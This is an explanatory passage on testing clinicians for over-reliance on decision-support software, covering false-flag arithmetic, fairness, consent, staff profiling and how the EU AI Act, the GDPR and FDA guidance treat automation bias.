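Suppose 200 of a health system's 1,000 clinicians over-rely on its software. A test for over-reliance flags 90% of them (90% sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the other clinicians unflagged (90% specificity).

| | Over-reliers | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 260 clinicians flagged, 80 (31%) do not over-rely. The test is wrong about only 10% of each group, but the group that doesn't over-rely is four times as large. If only 50 clinicians over-relied, the test would flag 45 of them and 95 others, so 68% of the flags would be wrong.

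Whether this matters depends on what the hospital does with a flag. Suppose it withholds low-confidence advice from flagged clinicians, and they respond like the trusting and discerning clinicians above. Each correctly flagged over-relier then gains 48 right decisions per 1,000, and each wrongly flagged clinician loses 12. If every clinician makes 1,000 decisions, the 180 over-reliers gain 8,640 right decisions and the 80 wrongly flagged clinicians lose 960. The net gain of 7,680 is 80% of the 9,600 that perfect labels would achieve. Withholding the advice from everyone would gain nothing overall here, because the 800 careful clinicians would lose as many right decisions as the 200 over-reliers gained.

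But 90% sensitivity and specificity is optimistic. In the early alien experiments, ten minutes of answers placed only about 70% of people in the correct half of the group. At 70% sensitivity and specificity, the test would flag 140 over-reliers and 240 others, and the policy would achieve only 40% of the possible benefit.

Averages can also hide serious harm concentrated in a few cases. One of the correct suggestions withheld from a wrongly flagged clinician might have been the only warning of a fatal dose. She may also take the lack of advice to mean that the software found nothing wrong. The wrong label can be hard to correct, because once the software stops showing her uncertain advice, it can no longer collect evidence that she would have handled it well.

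Several precautions limit this harm:

- The software tells her that it has withheld advice, and she can open it with one click.
- It never hides an alert about an immediate danger, such as a severe allergy, whatever her profile.
- It keeps showing her a random sample of the advice it would otherwise withhold, so that her record stays informative.
- It gives her the common design while the estimate is uncertain, and discards old estimates unless new evidence supports them.

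Retesting is particularly effective at removing wrong flags. If the 260 flagged clinicians take a second test of the same quality, it will flag 162 of the 180 over-reliers and only 8 of the 80 others, so fewer than 5% of the remaining flags will be wrong. However, the hospital will now miss 38 over-reliers instead of 20. The calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. A doctor wrongly flagged by the first test because it used conditions she seldom treats would probably be flagged again if the second test used them too.

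### Patients whose doctors see different advice

Two patients with the same symptoms might get different care because the software showed its suggestion to only one of their doctors. The other doctor's patient could reasonably complain that the hospital withheld relevant information from his doctor.

But identical information does not produce identical care. In the example, when all clinicians see all the advice, patients of trusting clinicians get the right decision 79.0% of the time and patients of discerning clinicians 86.0%. With correct labels, the personalised policy narrows that gap from 7 percentage points to about 2 by improving decisions for patients of trusting clinicians. If fairness means an equal chance of good care, personalising the support makes the hospital fairer.

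That reply is weaker for a patient whose doctor has been mislabelled, since his chance falls from 86.0% to 84.8% for someone else's benefit. Its strength also depends on the kind of advice. Few people would accept hiding a blood result from a doctor because she tends to overreact to them. There is less reason to include a program's low-confidence guess in the patient's record, but a well-tested risk score is more like a blood result. A hospital could meet part of the objection by changing when the advice appears or how the software explains it, while keeping the advice available to every doctor.

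Consent raises different problems for patients and clinicians. Hospitals don't usually ask patients to approve the layout of a doctor's screen, and asking about every adjustment would be impractical. But a trial that assigns layouts at random is research, so an ethics committee would have to decide what to tell patients. Clinicians can consent to profiling, but those who fear looking uncooperative are not really free to refuse. A fairer arrangement would let them choose the common design instead, without telling managers who had chosen it.

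### Employers, courts and the right to contest a profile

The best argument for letting managers see clinicians' profiles is that a hospital has a duty to its patients to act when it knows a doctor follows dangerous advice. Managers elsewhere already use similar tools. *AI at Work* (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, 2025) cites an OECD survey in which over 70% of the managers consulted said their firms used at least one automated tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate employees.

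If a profile affected promotion, it would soon become inaccurate, because doctors who wanted to look independent could override harmless suggestions. The software would then adapt to behaviour meant to impress managers. Even if doctors behaved normally, their profiles would be too unreliable to use for discipline if 31% of the flags were wrong. It would be safer to use individual profiles only to adjust the software's support, and to show managers figures only for whole departments. If a decision endangered a patient, the hospital could investigate it in the usual way, by reading the patient's records.

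Lawyers might want the profile too. A patient's lawyer could argue that the hospital knew the doctor relied too much on the software and left her unsupervised, while the hospital's lawyer could use her score to blame the doctor. Deleting old scores would limit both uses, but the hospital should keep a record of exactly what the software displayed. Without that record, a court might blame a doctor for ignoring advice that the software never showed her.

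A clinician should be able to see her profile, the decisions it is based on and how uncertain it is. She may know something the software doesn't take into account, such as that the 40 warnings she overrode all concerned two patients who had taken the drugs safely for years. Such openness could help people learn to pass the test, but the hospital can keep future probe questions secret and show her only the past ones. She needs those to challenge the result, and she might also learn from them.

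### Article 14 and the postponed European dates

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee the systems the Act classes as "high-risk", which it regulates more strictly than others. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The provider, usually the company that sells the system, must supply it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

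Making clinicians aware of automation bias is a modest goal, because knowing that software makes mistakes does not tell them which suggestion is wrong. The dermatologists and radiologists in earlier sections already knew that it makes mistakes. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act neglects the design and context that cause the bias because it concentrates on providers, and that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily check such requirements. An inspector can confirm that a manual warns about over-reliance, but needs an experiment to find out whether doctors over-rely less after reading it.

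Article 14 does not yet apply to high-risk systems because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed its start date.

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as evaluating employees | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

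Most AI-based decision support that counts as a medical device falls under the later date. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that a device is high-risk if the EU's device rules require an outside body to assess it, as they do for the vast majority of AI devices. Industry groups had asked lawmakers to regulate such devices under the device rules alone, but the final law made that change only for machinery. The Commission separately proposed in December 2025 to make the device rules the main framework, so the requirements could change again before 2028.

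Older software may be exempt for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Annex III rules will cover a system already on the market only if someone substantially modifies it after the new date, and the Omnibus treats medical devices the same way. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include software for some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

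A broader duty on staff training already applies, but the Omnibus weakened it. Providers and organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development.

### European limits on profiling staff

The profile itself may be high-risk even if the clinical software is not. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), draft Commission guidelines treat AI as high-risk if it is intended to monitor or evaluate performance at work, or to allocate tasks by individual behaviour or personal traits. Routine tools with little impact can fall outside this category, unless their output materially affects someone's rights or prospects. A program that changes only the timing of advice to a doctor might therefore be excluded, but a dashboard that ranks doctors by over-reliance would almost certainly be high-risk.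 The rules for the dashboard would apply from December 2027, eight months before those for the medical device whose use it monitors.

The Act lets some systems on the Annex III list avoid high-risk status if they pose little risk, but Faegre Drinker notes that this exemption does not cover any system that performs profiling. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. Estimating how readily a named doctor accepts advice appears to fit that definition.

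The GDPR restricts such profiles whether or not the AI Act applies. A hospital needs a legal basis for creating them, and consent is a weak one at work because it must be freely given. The hospital also has to state why it is collecting the data and collect no more than that purpose requires. A hospital that collected data to adjust the software could not simply reuse them to decide who gets promoted.

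Under the GDPR, clinicians can ask for a copy of their data and have inaccurate data corrected, though it is less clear how a doctor would prove that an estimate of her tendencies was inaccurate. The GDPR also limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Dismissing a clinician on the basis of a score would have such an effect, but changing the order of items on a screen probably would not.

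### The FDA's guidance and differences between users

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision support only if it is a medical device. FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which decision support counts as one. The latest version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January and is transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows how the agency interprets the law.

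Software for health professionals is exempt if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, it must work from medical information, and it must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's concern about automation bias affects how it applies the last criterion. The agency counts errors of both commission and omission as automation bias, and says urgency worsens it by leaving clinicians too little time to consider other information. It therefore treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as a device. For example, a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can be exempt from regulation as a device, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event in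 the next 24 hours cannot.

This could restrict personalised support. A developer might want to remove explanations for clinicians who trust the advice too much when it is explained. If those clinicians could no longer review the basis for the advice, the software might lose its exemption, even if their colleagues still saw the explanations. Putting the explanation behind a button would be safer, because the FDA accepts that developers may show the most relevant information first and make further detail available.

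Neither Article 14 nor the FDA guidance addresses differences in how much individual users rely on advice. Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, which permits personalised support but does not require it. The FDA asks developers to identify the intended user and match the level of detail to that user, but "user" here means a type of professional, such as a cardiologist. The guidance comes closest to individual differences when it mentions sets of standard orders tailored to "clinician preference". Strong and colleagues point to separate FDA principles on transparency that cover the performance of the human-AI team, but good average performance can hide the fact that some clinicians perform worse with the software.

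Both texts also describe automation bias only as over-reliance. A developer could follow them by giving every clinician the same warning against it, and a doctor who already rejects too much good advice might then reject even more.
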